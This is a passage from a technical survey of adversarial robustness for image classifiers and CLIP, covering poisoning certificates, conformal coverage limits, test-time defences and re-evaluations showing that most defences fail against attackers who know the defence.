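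Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images, without their labels, and use only the labels from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, at 89.0% accuracy.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each training example in several models instead of one. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poisoning that any learner can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that the models need as little data as possible to learn the task. Weak certificates on hard tasks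 would then result mostly from how much data those tasks require.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificates also apply to backdoor attacks if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. Otherwise, the vote on the input with the trigger could be stable but wrong.

### Coverage on average and coverage for one person

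A guarantee of correctness can be probabilistic. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that return a set of possible labels, or a range of values, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the simplest form, split conformal prediction.

For 90% coverage, the developer might set aside 999 labelled images that the classifier has not trained on and score each one as 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the true label. The threshold is the 900th smallest score. If it is 0.85, the system lists every label with a confidence of at least 0.15. For a new image with confidences of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and less than 0.15 for every other label, the system lists "cat" and "dog".

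The set contains the true label with at least 90% probability even if the classifier is bad, although a bad classifier produces large sets. The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that the new example's score is as likely as any of the 999 others to hold any given rank. An attacker who alters or selects the new input breaks this assumption, so the method on its own offers no guarantee under attack.

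Even without an attacker, the 90% is an average over all inputs, called marginal coverage. Suppose a clinic gives 1,000 patients a predicted range for their recovery time, and 900 of the ranges are right. Fifty of the patients have a rare condition, and only 25 of their ranges are right. The other 950 patients have 875 correct ranges, or about 92%. The clinic's ranges are therefore 90% reliable overall, but only 50% reliable for patients with the rare condition.

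#### Why coverage at a single point is impossible

Patients would prefer conditional coverage, a probability of at least 90% given their own features:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge 0.9\quad\text{for almost every }x.$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) restates an earlier proof that no method can usefully guarantee, for every distribution, that its predicted range will contain the true value with a chosen probability at each individual input. A method with this guarantee would have to give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of its own.

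The reason is that the data can't rule out an exception at exactly $x$. Suppose a method is trained on 1,000 examples, and a second distribution matches the real one except that, one time in a million, it produces the input $x$ with some strange value $y$. A sample of 1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of including this exception, so the method behaves almost identically under both distributions. Under the second distribution, the true value at $x$ is always $y$, so a method with a 90% guarantee at $x$ must include $y$ in its range at least 90% of the time, and therefore at least 89.9% of the time under the real distribution. The exception can be as rare as we like, and $y$ can be any value, so every value must be in the range at least 90% of the time. A method can satisfy this by returning every possible value nine times out of ten and no values the tenth time, which gives the patient no information.

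The argument fails for inputs that recur exactly, because the developer can check the method on past occurrences. For example, if a spam filter has processed the same wording hundreds of times, the developer can give a guarantee for that wording. But photographs and medical records rarely recur exactly. A developer can also avoid the problem by assuming that the outcome changes smoothly with the input, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption and holds only approximately for a finite sample.

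#### The guarantees that remain

A weaker aim is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population, whoever its members are. A developer can achieve this by raising marginal coverage. Suppose $\delta$ is 5%. If at most 0.5% of all ranges are wrong, then at most 10% of the ranges in any such group are wrong, even if every error falls in that group. The clinic would need 99.5% marginal coverage, and if its errors follow a bell curve, the ranges would be about 1.7 times as wide as at 90%. Barber and colleagues prove that, when no single input has positive probability, no method can do much better without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

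Much better guarantees are possible for groups the developer names in advance. The developer calculates a separate threshold for each group from that group's examples, and the coverage then holds within each group. A clinic could fix a problem with the rare condition this way only if it suspected the problem beforehand. Each group needs about $1/\alpha$ examples, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate. With fewer than nine examples, the method can guarantee 90% coverage only by returning every possible value.

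The operator can also group inputs by their true label, even though the label of a new input is unknown. The method tests each candidate label against past examples of that label and keeps the labels that fit. For pictures of cats, the resulting set includes "cat" at least 90% of the time, and the same is true for every other class. This prevents a good average from hiding poor results on classes that are hard to recognise, but still only for unaltered inputs.

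Families of simple groups, such as everyone whose features are within some distance of a given patient's, fall between named groups and arbitrary ones. Barber and colleagues show that useful ranges are possible if the family's VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples. For groups defined by distance, the VC dimension is one more than the number of features. For a slightly stronger form of coverage, they prove that a clinic with 3,072 features per patient (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) would need more than about 1,500 examples to improve on the arbitrary-group result at all.

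### Certifying that a label is correct

Balcan and colleagues certify correctness by making assumptions about the true labels instead of the inputs. Their robustly-reliable learner returns a label $y$ and a level $\eta$ for each input. The label is certain to be correct if the true labelling rule belongs to a family of classifiers that the developer has chosen and the attacker has corrupted at most a share $\eta$ of the training examples. The guarantee holds even if the poisoning is aimed at that one input.

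The learner considers every classifier in the family that disagrees with at most a share $\eta$ of the training labels. The true rule is one of them, because it can disagree only with corrupted examples. If all these classifiers give the input the same label, that label must be correct.

To find the largest possible $\eta$, the learner trains two classifiers for each new input, each forced to give that input a different one of the two possible labels. Suppose that, on 10,000 training messages, the best classifier that labels the new message "spam" makes 20 errors and the best one that labels it "legitimate" makes 300. For "legitimate" to be correct, the attacker must have corrupted at least 300 examples. The learner therefore answers "spam" and certifies that answer against up to 299 corrupted examples.

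No learner of this kind can certify more inputs. If two classifiers in the family disagree on at most a share $2\eta$ of the training examples, an attacker can relabel half of the examples they disagree on so that both fit the data equally well. When the two give a new input different labels, nobody can tell from the data which label is right.

How often the certificate is missing depends on the family. For linear classifiers with $d$ features and inputs spread evenly over a ball, the share of inputs without a certificate is at most

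$$\pi\sqrt{d}\,(2\eta+\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for the limited size of the training set. With nine features, 1% of the data corrupted and $\epsilon$ at 0.1%, this is about 20%, so the learner certifies at least 80% of inputs. With 230 features the formula exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

The assumption that the true rule belongs to the family is hard to check. Balcan and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for families in which no classifier is perfect even on clean data. Under this guarantee, the learner can be wrong about an input only if every low-error classifier in the family is also wrong about it. The basic certificate also assumes that nobody has altered the new input, although later work extends the approach to attacks at test time.

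#### Flexible families

A larger family of classifiers is more likely to contain the true rule but produces fewer certificates. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out that the learner must decline to answer when two classifiers in the family fit the training data perfectly but disagree about the input. Neural networks large enough to fit any labels can fit the training data with either label on almost any new input, so a learner using them would almost never issue a certificate.

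They solve this by adding an assumption about how complicated the true rule is. For a given number of corrupted examples, their learner returns a label and a complexity limit, and the label is certain to be correct if the true rule is simpler than the limit.

For example, suppose training examples at 1, 2 and 3 on a line have label A and those at 6, 7 and 8 have label B. A rule's complexity is the number of times its label changes along the line. A rule that labels 2.5 as A needs one change, between 3 and 6. A rule that labels it B needs three: from A to B, back to A at 3, and then to B again. So A is the correct label for 2.5 if none of the data are corrupted and the true rule has fewer than three changes. At 4.5, either label needs only one change, so there is no certificate.

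The certificate at 2.5 also fails if one example may be corrupted. A rule that switches from A to B just after 2 changes only once and disagrees only with the example at 3, which the attacker could have inserted.

The original learner has to retrain for every input, which is rarely practical for a large model. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Blum and Saless give faster algorithms for some simple families, including one for rules on a line. The operator must still decide how complicated the true rule could be, and if that limit is too low, the learner can certify a wrong label.

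## How a defence can be aimed at one input

A per-input defence tries to make one prediction harder to change, or to correct a prediction that an attacker has already changed. A certificate only measures how much tampering a prediction can withstand. What the defence can achieve depends on what the defender knows. A defender who has the input and its true label before the attack can reduce the input's robust loss directly. An operator who has only the observed input must minimise a substitute for that loss, because computing it requires the true label.

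### Storing the answer

If the defender knows in advance which image matters and what its label is, the simplest defence is to store both. Whenever an observed image differs from the stored one by at most 8 steps at every pixel, the system returns the stored label instead of the classifier's prediction. No allowed change can then cause an error on that image, so its robust 0-1 loss is zero. Other users are almost unaffected, since photographs of different things are rarely this similar.

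This works for digital files that the system will receive again, but not for physical objects, because every photograph of an object has a different angle, background and lighting. However, the defender may be able to change the object itself.

### Designing objects that are easy to recognise

The operator of a drone can repaint its landing pad, and a factory can put stickers on the parts that its robots handle. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, choose such patterns by reversing the usual attack. An attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, whereas the designer looks for the one that lowers it most:

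$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

The model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. The designer can't control every pixel of a future photograph, so the set $\Delta$ contains only changes to a patch on the object or to its surface texture. Designing a patch for one class takes four steps.

1. The designer takes a training image of that class and pastes the patch onto it at a random position, size and angle.
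2. The designer calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the loss.
3. The designer changes the patch slightly to lower the loss.
4. The designer repeats this with other images until the loss stops falling.

For a texture, the designer uses a computer model of the object and renders it in random positions against random backgrounds.

A patch 5% of the image's size raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs by 31.7 percentage points, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption. The designers had not used any of these corruptions to make the patch. But the tests covered accidental damage, not attacks, and the method minimises an average over random placements, not the worst case. The patch may also push other objects towards the same class, which could make it useful to an attacker who copies it.

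### Altering an image before the attack

Someone who uploads a photograph controls it before an attacker can intercept it. Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, use this head start to replace the original image $x_o$ with a nearly identical one, $x_r$, that is harder to attack:

$$\min_{\|x_r-x_o\|\le\delta}\;\;\max_{\|x_a-x_r\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(\theta,x_a,\hat y(x_o)\big).$$

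Here $\delta$ limits the user's change, $\varepsilon$ limits the attacker's, and $\hat y(x_o)$ is the model's label for the original image. The formula has the same structure as adversarial training, except that the outer minimisation changes one image instead of the model's parameters.

1. The user's software starts at the original image or at a random point close to it.
2. It attacks the current image several times with projected gradient descent, from different random starting points.
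3. It averages the gradients of the resulting losses and moves the image a small step in the direction that lowers them.
4. If the image is now too far from the original, the software moves it back within the limit. It then returns to the second step.

The user discards the original and uploads only the altered version. Moon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, letting the user and the attacker each change a pixel by up to 8 steps. An adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.7% to 81.7% when the attacker didn't know anyone had altered the images. The network's accuracy without an attack was 86.7%, so under attack it kept the right label on about 94% of the images it had originally classified correctly, up from 60%.

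Users rarely label their photographs, so the method uses the model's own prediction for the original. If that prediction is wrong, as it was for about 13% of the images, the method makes the wrong label harder to change.

Moon and colleagues also train networks to suit this defence. They move each training image to lower its loss, attack the moved image, and then update the network's parameters on the attacked image. Ordinary adversarial training is meant to keep every original image far from the decision boundary, whereas this method allows an original to lie near the boundary as long as the user can move it somewhere safer.

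#### When the user doesn't know the model

A user often doesn't know which model a website runs. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) address this with two models that the user can run privately. An accurate classifier supplies the label, and an adversarially trained network, called the backbone, supplies the gradients. The method assumes that attacks on different models exploit some of the same weaknesses, so that protection designed for the backbone also works on the website's model.

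The software first adjusts the image to lower the backbone's loss. It then calculates an attack and applies the opposite change, so if the attack would darken a pixel by two steps, the software brightens it by two. For both changes, it averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image to avoid relying on details peculiar to the backbone. The process takes 0.02 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. It protects only images that have gone through it, and Wang, Chang and colleagues say it doesn't work for target models that have no robustness of their own.

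Advance protection can also be certified. Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, use tools that calculate how far a network's outputs can move under any change to the input up to a given size, then choose a protective alteration for which every such attack fails. A second network can produce the alteration quickly without knowing the true label.

### Why the same step fails after the attack

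Once an attack has happened, a defence can still alter the observed input to make the model more confident. *Anti-adversary* methods do this. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) adds a layer in front of the classifier that replaces an input $x$ with $x+\gamma$, where

$$\gamma=\arg\min_{\zeta}\;\ell\big(\theta,x+\zeta,\hat y(x)\big).$$

The predicted label $\hat y(x)$ replaces the missing true label. This works well when the prediction is right, but if the attacker has already changed the prediction, minimising this loss strengthens the error.

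#### Example: a linear classifier

A linear classifier calculates the score $s=3x_1-x_2$ from two features and returns "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. Both the attacker and the defender can change each feature by up to 0.5, which changes the score by at most $0.5\times3+0.5\times1=2$. The input $(1, 2)$ is positive and has a score of 1.

| What happens to the input | Final input | Score | Label returned |
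|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 2) | 1 | Positive |
| Attack | (0.5, 2.5) | −1 | Negative |
| Attack, then a step that raises confidence | (0, 3) | −3 | Negative |
| A step that raises confidence, then an attack | (1, 2) | 1 | Positive |

A defender who acts first moves the input to $(1.5, 1.5)$, where the score is 3, and the attack only returns the input to its starting point. A defender who acts second sees a negative score and makes it more negative.

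The same is true of every linear classifier. Write its score as $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change to each feature. The step that raises confidence most changes the score to

$$s(x)+\operatorname{sign}\big(s(x)\big)\,\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

The score moves away from zero but keeps its sign, so the defended classifier gives every input the same label as the undefended one. An attacker can therefore break exactly the same inputs as before.

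*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) makes the same objection to the anti-adversary layer for neural networks. Since the layer doesn't move the decision boundary, any measured gain in robustness must come from attacks failing to find the errors. Many attacks measure how the loss changes when the input changes slightly. If the layer makes the network extremely confident about nearly every input, the loss barely changes. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a two-class model's probability rounds to exactly 1 when its score is above about 17, so small changes to the input may have no visible effect.

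#### What would correct the answer

To correct the attacked input $(0.5, 2.5)$, the defence needs information that the score doesn't contain. Suppose that all natural inputs lie on the line $x_2=2x_1$ and are positive when $x_1>0$. The attacked input is off this line, and the nearest point on the line is $(1.1, 2.2)$. That point has a score of 1.1, so moving the input there restores the right label.

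This correction gives protection even against an attacker who knows about it. No allowed attack can move the corrected $x_1$ by more than 0.3, so an attacker can break only natural inputs with $x_1$ between −0.3 and 0.3. Without the correction, that range would be −2 to 2.

A defender who does not know the equation of the line can use neighbouring data instead. If the defender has labelled examples all along the line, those nearest to $(0.5, 2.5)$ lie around $(1.1, 2.2)$ and are positive, so the defender can use their label.

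### Purification with a generative model

Photographs don't lie on a simple line, so many purifiers use a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic images, to estimate what a natural image looks like. *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation* (Blau, Ganz and colleagues) describes these methods as projecting an attacked image back onto the set of natural images.

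The projection method depends on the kind of generative model. Some turn a short list of numbers into an image, and the defence searches for the numbers whose image is closest to the observed one. Others compute small changes that would make an image more realistic, and the defence applies a series of them.

With a diffusion model, the defence first adds noise to the observed image:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{a}\,x'+\sqrt{1-a}\,\xi.$$

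Here $x'$ is the observed image, $\xi$ is random noise and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 0.9, the image has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise about 0.32. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, filling in details typical of natural images.

The noise can hide the attacker's change at any single pixel, but a pattern spread over thousands of pixels may survive. The method therefore also depends on the diffusion model not restoring that pattern. A lower $a$ removes more of the attack but also more of the picture, so the model may reconstruct a cat as a dog.

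All these methods replace the loss with some measure of how unnatural the image looks. This measure does not use the current prediction, so the label can change. But the classifier can still mislabel a natural-looking image, and purification may cause it to mislabel an unaltered image that it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

### Comparing the distance to every class

TETRA, a method from Blau and colleagues, relies on a property of adversarially trained classifiers instead of a separate generative model. When someone changes an image to raise such a classifier's confidence in "cat", the changes tend to look like parts of a cat, whereas with ordinary classifiers they usually look like noise.

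TETRA tries to turn the observed image into each class and picks the class that requires the smallest change.

1. For each class $k$, it searches for a change $\delta_k$ that minimises
$$\ell(\theta,x'+\delta_k,k)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta_k\|_2^2.$$
The loss favours a confident prediction of class $k$, and the other term penalises large changes. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.
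2. It measures the length of each change.
3. It returns the class with the shortest change.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the classifier returns "horse". The picture still looks like a cat, so TETRA has to add some features of a horse to get a confident "horse". If TETRA needs a smaller change to get a confident "cat", it returns "cat".

TETRA could never correct a linear classifier. The class already predicted always needs the smaller change, because the score has the right sign for that class and the slope is the same everywhere. TETRA can correct a neural network because the network's slope varies between inputs. It also uses the network's behaviour in the region around the input, and depends on that behaviour being more reliable than the original prediction.

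The method needs a separate search for each class, which is slow for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A faster version searches only the classes that the classifier initially ranks highest. Searching ten classes takes a hundredth of the computation, but an attacker can defeat this version by pushing the true class out of the top ten.

### Adapting the model at test time

A defence can also leave the observed input mostly alone and adjust the model. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, do this with a method called dent, short for defensive entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

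$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. For two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. The operator can calculate it without a label, so dent uses entropy as its substitute for the loss.

Dent changes only a small part of the model, the batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract an average from each internal feature, divide the result by the feature's spread, and then apply an adjustable scale and shift. Dent processes test inputs in batches of 128.

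1. It replaces the averages and spreads stored during training with those of the current batch.
2. It adjusts the scales and shifts to lower the entropy of the predictions. It also adjusts how much it blurs the images.
3. It repeats these updates, and the adapted model labels the batch.
4. It resets all the adjustments before the next batch arrives.

For a single input, lowering the entropy has the same weakness as the anti-adversary step. In a two-class linear model, entropy is highest at a score of zero, so an update that lowers it moves the score further from zero without changing its sign.

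Dent can change the answer for one input because it uses the rest of the batch. Suppose an attack raises some internal feature by two units in every image. The batch average also rises by two, so subtracting the average removes the change. But if the attacker alters only one of 128 images, the average rises by only 2/128, and nearly all of the change remains. Shared scales and shifts can also change an answer. If most of the batch has positive scores, a shift that increases them lowers the total entropy. The same shift may push an input with a score of −0.2 across the boundary, which may be the wrong direction for that input.

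A variant called dent+ gives each input its own scales and shifts. It also favours varied labels across the batch, so it still uses information from other inputs.

Wang, Ju and colleagues argue that the defence has an advantage because it moves last, after the attacker has submitted the input. They present dent as the kind of changing defence that Goodfellow had called for to stop attackers from reusing a known mistake. However, dent makes no random choices and resets after each batch, so an attacker who can resubmit the same whole batch should get the same mistake.

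### Defences for the image-text model CLIP

Since 2025, several test-time defences have focused on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's embedding with those of prompts such as "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog", and picks the most similar. CLIP can handle new classes without retraining, since the operator only has to write new prompts. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for such a large model and can weaken this ability, which makes test-time defences attractive.

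#### Counterattacks

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, build on an earlier method called the test-time counterattack, or TTC. If $f$ is CLIP's image encoder, TTC searches for the small change that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it is:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\|f(x'+\delta)-f(x')\|_2.$$

The idea is that the attacker has moved the image into a bad region of the embedding space, so any large move may get it out. To avoid disturbing unaltered images, TTC first adds a little random noise and uses the resulting shift in the embedding to decide whether to counterattack.

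Unlike a step that raises confidence, this one can change the answer, but nothing in the objective favours the right answer. In the linear example, the points furthest from a score of −1 have scores of 1 and −3, and only one of them has the right sign.

Kim and Um's method, MAC, adds information from several versions, or views, of the image.

1. It makes copies with random rotations or other geometric changes, altered colours, blur or noise, and keeps the observed image as one of the views.
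2. It calculates a counterattack for each view.
3. It transforms each view once more and measures how far the embedding moves, relative to its original length. This distance $d_i$ is the "corruption degree" of view $i$.
4. It multiplies each counterattack by a weight between 0 and 1,
$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_i-\tau)/T}},$$
where $\tau$ is a threshold and $T$ controls how sharply the weight rises around it.
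5. It averages the similarity scores of all the views and picks the best class.

A view at the threshold gets half of its counterattack, one $2T$ above it gets 88%, and one $2T$ below it gets 12%. On ImageNet, the average corruption degree rose steadily with attack strength, which supports using corruption degree as a guide. Because this result is an average, it doesn't show how reliably the measure separates a single attacked image from one that is merely unusual.

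#### Prompt tuning

Other methods change the prompts and leave the image unchanged. The prompts enter CLIP as lists of numbers, which a defence can adjust gradually even when the result no longer corresponds to any words. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) describes two such methods. R-TPT creates many views of the observed image and adjusts the prompts to lower the entropy of the predictions. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to views whose embeddings are close to those of other views. TAPT adjusts prompts for both the text and the image, and also tries to match the statistics of the views to a reference distribution.

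Neighbouring views help only if the attack has failed on most of them. Su and Balogh point out that wrongly classified views can also be confident and lie close together, in which case R-TPT would rely on them.

Tuning prompts separately for every image is slow. Su and Balogh found that R-TPT took 916 seconds to classify 1,000 images, while TTC took 21 and undefended CLIP took about 4.

#### Correcting the embedding

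Su and Balogh's method, ATAC, corrects the embedding directly and took 18 seconds for 1,000 images. It relies on the observation that a rotation or reflection usually disrupts an attacker's pattern more than it changes what CLIP recognises in the picture.

1. ATAC makes five views by reflecting the image and rotating it by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction.
2. It calculates the difference between the embedding of the observed image and that of each view.
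3. It averages the five differences and checks how closely each one points in the direction of the average, using cosine similarity.
4. If the mean similarity is above 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, ATAC treats the image as attacked and corrects its embedding along the average direction. Otherwise it leaves the embedding unchanged.

The differences should point in various directions if the image is unaltered, but in a similar direction if it has been attacked, because each view then undoes part of the same attack. Su and Balogh also mention CLIPure, which works on the embedding too but purifies it, for example with a diffusion model of embeddings.

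ATAC gets some of its information from the attack itself. A standard attack increases the loss for the true label, which pushes the embedding away from the true class, and the direction of that push partly reveals the true class. Su and Balogh tested this explanation with attacks that made less use of the true label. Some stopped as soon as the prediction changed, some aimed at a particular wrong label, and others ignored labels and just moved the embedding. ATAC corrected fewer images in all three cases, so an attacker can weaken this defence by choosing a different objective, without making a larger change to the image.

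## What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Most per-input defences look strong in their developers' first tests. The developers usually attack the undefended model, pass the altered images through the defence and count the correct labels. This measures robustness against an oblivious attacker, who does not know about the defence. A defence-aware attacker, who optimises against the defence as well, usually causes far more images to be mislabelled.

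A robust accuracy figure for a per-input defence also means little without the figure for the static model underneath. If the classifier correctly labels 60% of attacked images both with and without the defence, the defence has not improved robust accuracy.

### Why these defences are hard to test

Attacks such as projected gradient descent need the slope of the loss, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. For a static network, one backward pass gives this slope. A defence that runs 40 rounds of optimisation before each prediction may contain operations with no usable slope. Over many rounds, the slope can also become extremely small or extremely large. If the attack then fails, a small change to the image may still cause a wrong prediction, because the attack was searching in the wrong direction.

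Testers often get round this with an approximation called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). They run the whole defence forwards, but calculate the slope as if some awkward part had left its input unchanged. The resulting direction is only roughly right but often good enough.

If a defence adds random noise, a change to the input that fools it once may fail the next time. The attacker has to average the gradient over many runs, which multiplies the computation needed for each attack.

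The slowest defence in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* already took 518 times as long per prediction as its static model. An attack that took one hour against the static model would take more than 21 days against the defence with the same number of predictions.

Standard attack software can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When AutoAttack fails to change an image's label, it returns the original image. One defence, SODEF, was built on a classifier with a robust accuracy of 53.9%, so running AutoAttack on that classifier and passing the results to SODEF tests it on mostly unaltered images. SODEF's accuracy in this test was 60.9%, an apparent gain of 7 points. When testers sent it the most damaging version of every image, including those that had not fooled the underlying classifier, its accuracy fell to 52.2%.

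### Nine defences tested again

The study tested nine published defences on CIFAR-10, including SODEF. The testers assumed that the attacker knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it will draw. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps, or 2 steps for closed-loop control. The table gives robust accuracy and the time per prediction relative to the static model.

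| Defence | What it does at test time | Claimed | Re-measured | Static model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | Raises confidence in the predicted label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| HD | Changes the image to raise the summed loss over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Contrastive purifier | Changes the image so that transformed copies of it have similar features | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
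| SODEF | Passes features through a layer designed to settle into stable states | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| AID-purifier | Changes the image until a second network rates it as unaltered | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Score-based purifier | Adds noise, then makes the image more realistic | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| ATLD+ | Takes one step towards images that a second network rates as unaltered | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
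| Closed-loop control | Corrects the network's internal features | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Self-supervised purifier | Changes the image until two transformed copies give the same output | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

For closed-loop control, the testers had to train their own network, and their repeat of the original test gave 34.5% instead of 50%.

#### No gain over robust models

The first five defences in the table use adversarially trained classifiers. None did better than its classifier alone, and four did worse, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Most of the tests used 1,000 images, so a one-point loss is only about ten images, which is weak evidence of harm.

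The anti-adversary layer's claimed accuracy of 79.2% under attack did not reflect a real gain. It came from attacks that follow the model's confidence scores, which the layer pushes close to their maximum. The testers used RayS, an attack that sees only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image, and accuracy was 66.6% with or without the layer. Changes prepared on the static classifier alone lowered both figures to 63.7%, so even an attacker who doesn't know about the layer can defeat it.

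A defence that alters every image can weaken a robust model, because it may push an image across the decision boundary when an attacker has left it just on the correct side. AID-purifier appeared to raise robust accuracy from 49.3% to 56.0% when testers attacked only the static classifier. When they attacked the classifier and purifier together, accuracy was 43.8%, lower than without the purifier.

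#### Some gain over weak models

The other four defences started from classifiers with little or no robustness. All four improved on them, but three gained only about 4 to 6 points. The self-supervised purifier, for example, had scored 51.0% against a single-step attack on its static model. Its accuracy fell to 3.7% when the testers ran 1,000 iterations and averaged the slope over the purifier's intermediate images, so that every stage of purification moved towards a wrong label.

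The score-based purifier is the exception, raising robust accuracy from zero to 33.7% without any change to the classifier. That helps an operator who can't retrain a model, but the five adversarially trained classifiers in the table scored between 49.3% and 66.6% with no defence added. The purifier's true robust accuracy may also be below 33.7%, because the attack ran for only 10 iterations, each averaged over 200 random runs.

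A gain over a weak model doesn't show that the defence would help a strong one. AID-purifier lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but raised it on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, from 10.5% to 29.1%, or to 25.0% under a longer attack. The static classifier used on SVHN was unusually weak. The testers got more than 40% on the same task with standard adversarial training and no purifier.

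### Defences that retrain on the test inputs

A transductive learner can use the unlabelled test inputs to adjust or retrain its model before labelling them. This seems to make the attack difficult, because the model the attacker must fool depends on the images they submit and doesn't exist until they have submitted them.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) show that an attacker who knows the defence's procedure, but not its random choices, can test an attack in advance by running the procedure themselves.

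1. The attacker alters a batch of images to fool the original model.
2. The attacker runs a private copy of the defence on the altered batch, which produces an adapted model.
3. The attacker alters the original batch again, this time looking for changes that fool all the models collected so far.
4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps several times, then submits the batch that did most damage in rehearsal.

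An attack that fools only the latest model can fail, because the defence adapts again when the new batch arrives. Changes that fool a collection of models are more likely to work on the next model.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 steps per pixel. RMC retrains the model for each input on the stored training examples most similar to it. DANN, which Chen and colleagues adapted from another field, trains a new network on both the labelled training images and the unlabelled test batch. The dent+ result is for the most robust of seven static models.

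| Defence | Static model alone | AutoAttack on the static model | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DANN, ordinary network | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| dent+, adversarially trained network | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% |
| Adversarial retraining for each batch | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

RMC followed the pattern of the nine defences, giving an ordinary network a little protection but making an adversarially trained one easier to attack.

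Under the strongest attack, dent+ gained between 0.9 and 2.4 points over six of the seven static models and did 0.6 points worse than the other. It had appeared to gain 21 to 27 points over each of them when Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack directly on the adapting model. The attacker hardly needed to simulate the adaptation in advance, because projected gradient descent on the static model did almost as much damage, as long as it aimed for confident errors, which dent tends to reinforce.

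#### A gain from fresh randomness

The most encouraging result, in the last row of the table, comes from adversarially retraining the network for every batch. The defender uses new random starting parameters and makes new random choices during training, so the attacker can train similar networks but can't reproduce the one that will label the batch. Retraining raised robust accuracy by 8.8 points on CIFAR-10, and from 86.6% to 94.3% on MNIST's handwritten digits.

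The comparison somewhat favours the defence, because the static figure comes from an attack on the network itself, while the figure for retraining comes from attacks prepared on similar networks. An attacker who trained many more similar networks might narrow the gap. The defender also has to run a full round of adversarial training before labelling each batch, which rules the method out for most services.

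#### Declining to answer

Another transductive learner, URejectron, can decline to classify inputs that look unlike its training data. It has theoretical guarantees for simple families of classifiers. Chen and colleagues tested it with a deep network on traffic signs, where it worked against attacks by projected gradient descent. But it accepted and mislabelled images that a different attack had slightly changed. It also rejected harmless images that were slightly brighter than usual.

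### Using the adaptation to break one input

If a defence learns from a whole batch, an attacker may be able to make the network mislabel one image without altering that image. Dent, for example, subtracts the batch average from each internal feature. Suppose an image has a value of 3 for some feature, the usual average is 1, and the network gives the right label as long as the difference is positive. The attacker controls 64 of the 128 images in the batch. If they raise the feature's value in those images to slightly above 5, the batch average rises above 3. The difference for the target image is then negative and its label changes.

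The usual threat model doesn't cover this attack, because it limits only changes to the target image, and the attack leaves that image unchanged. A certificate for the static model wouldn't help either, since the defence has altered the model.

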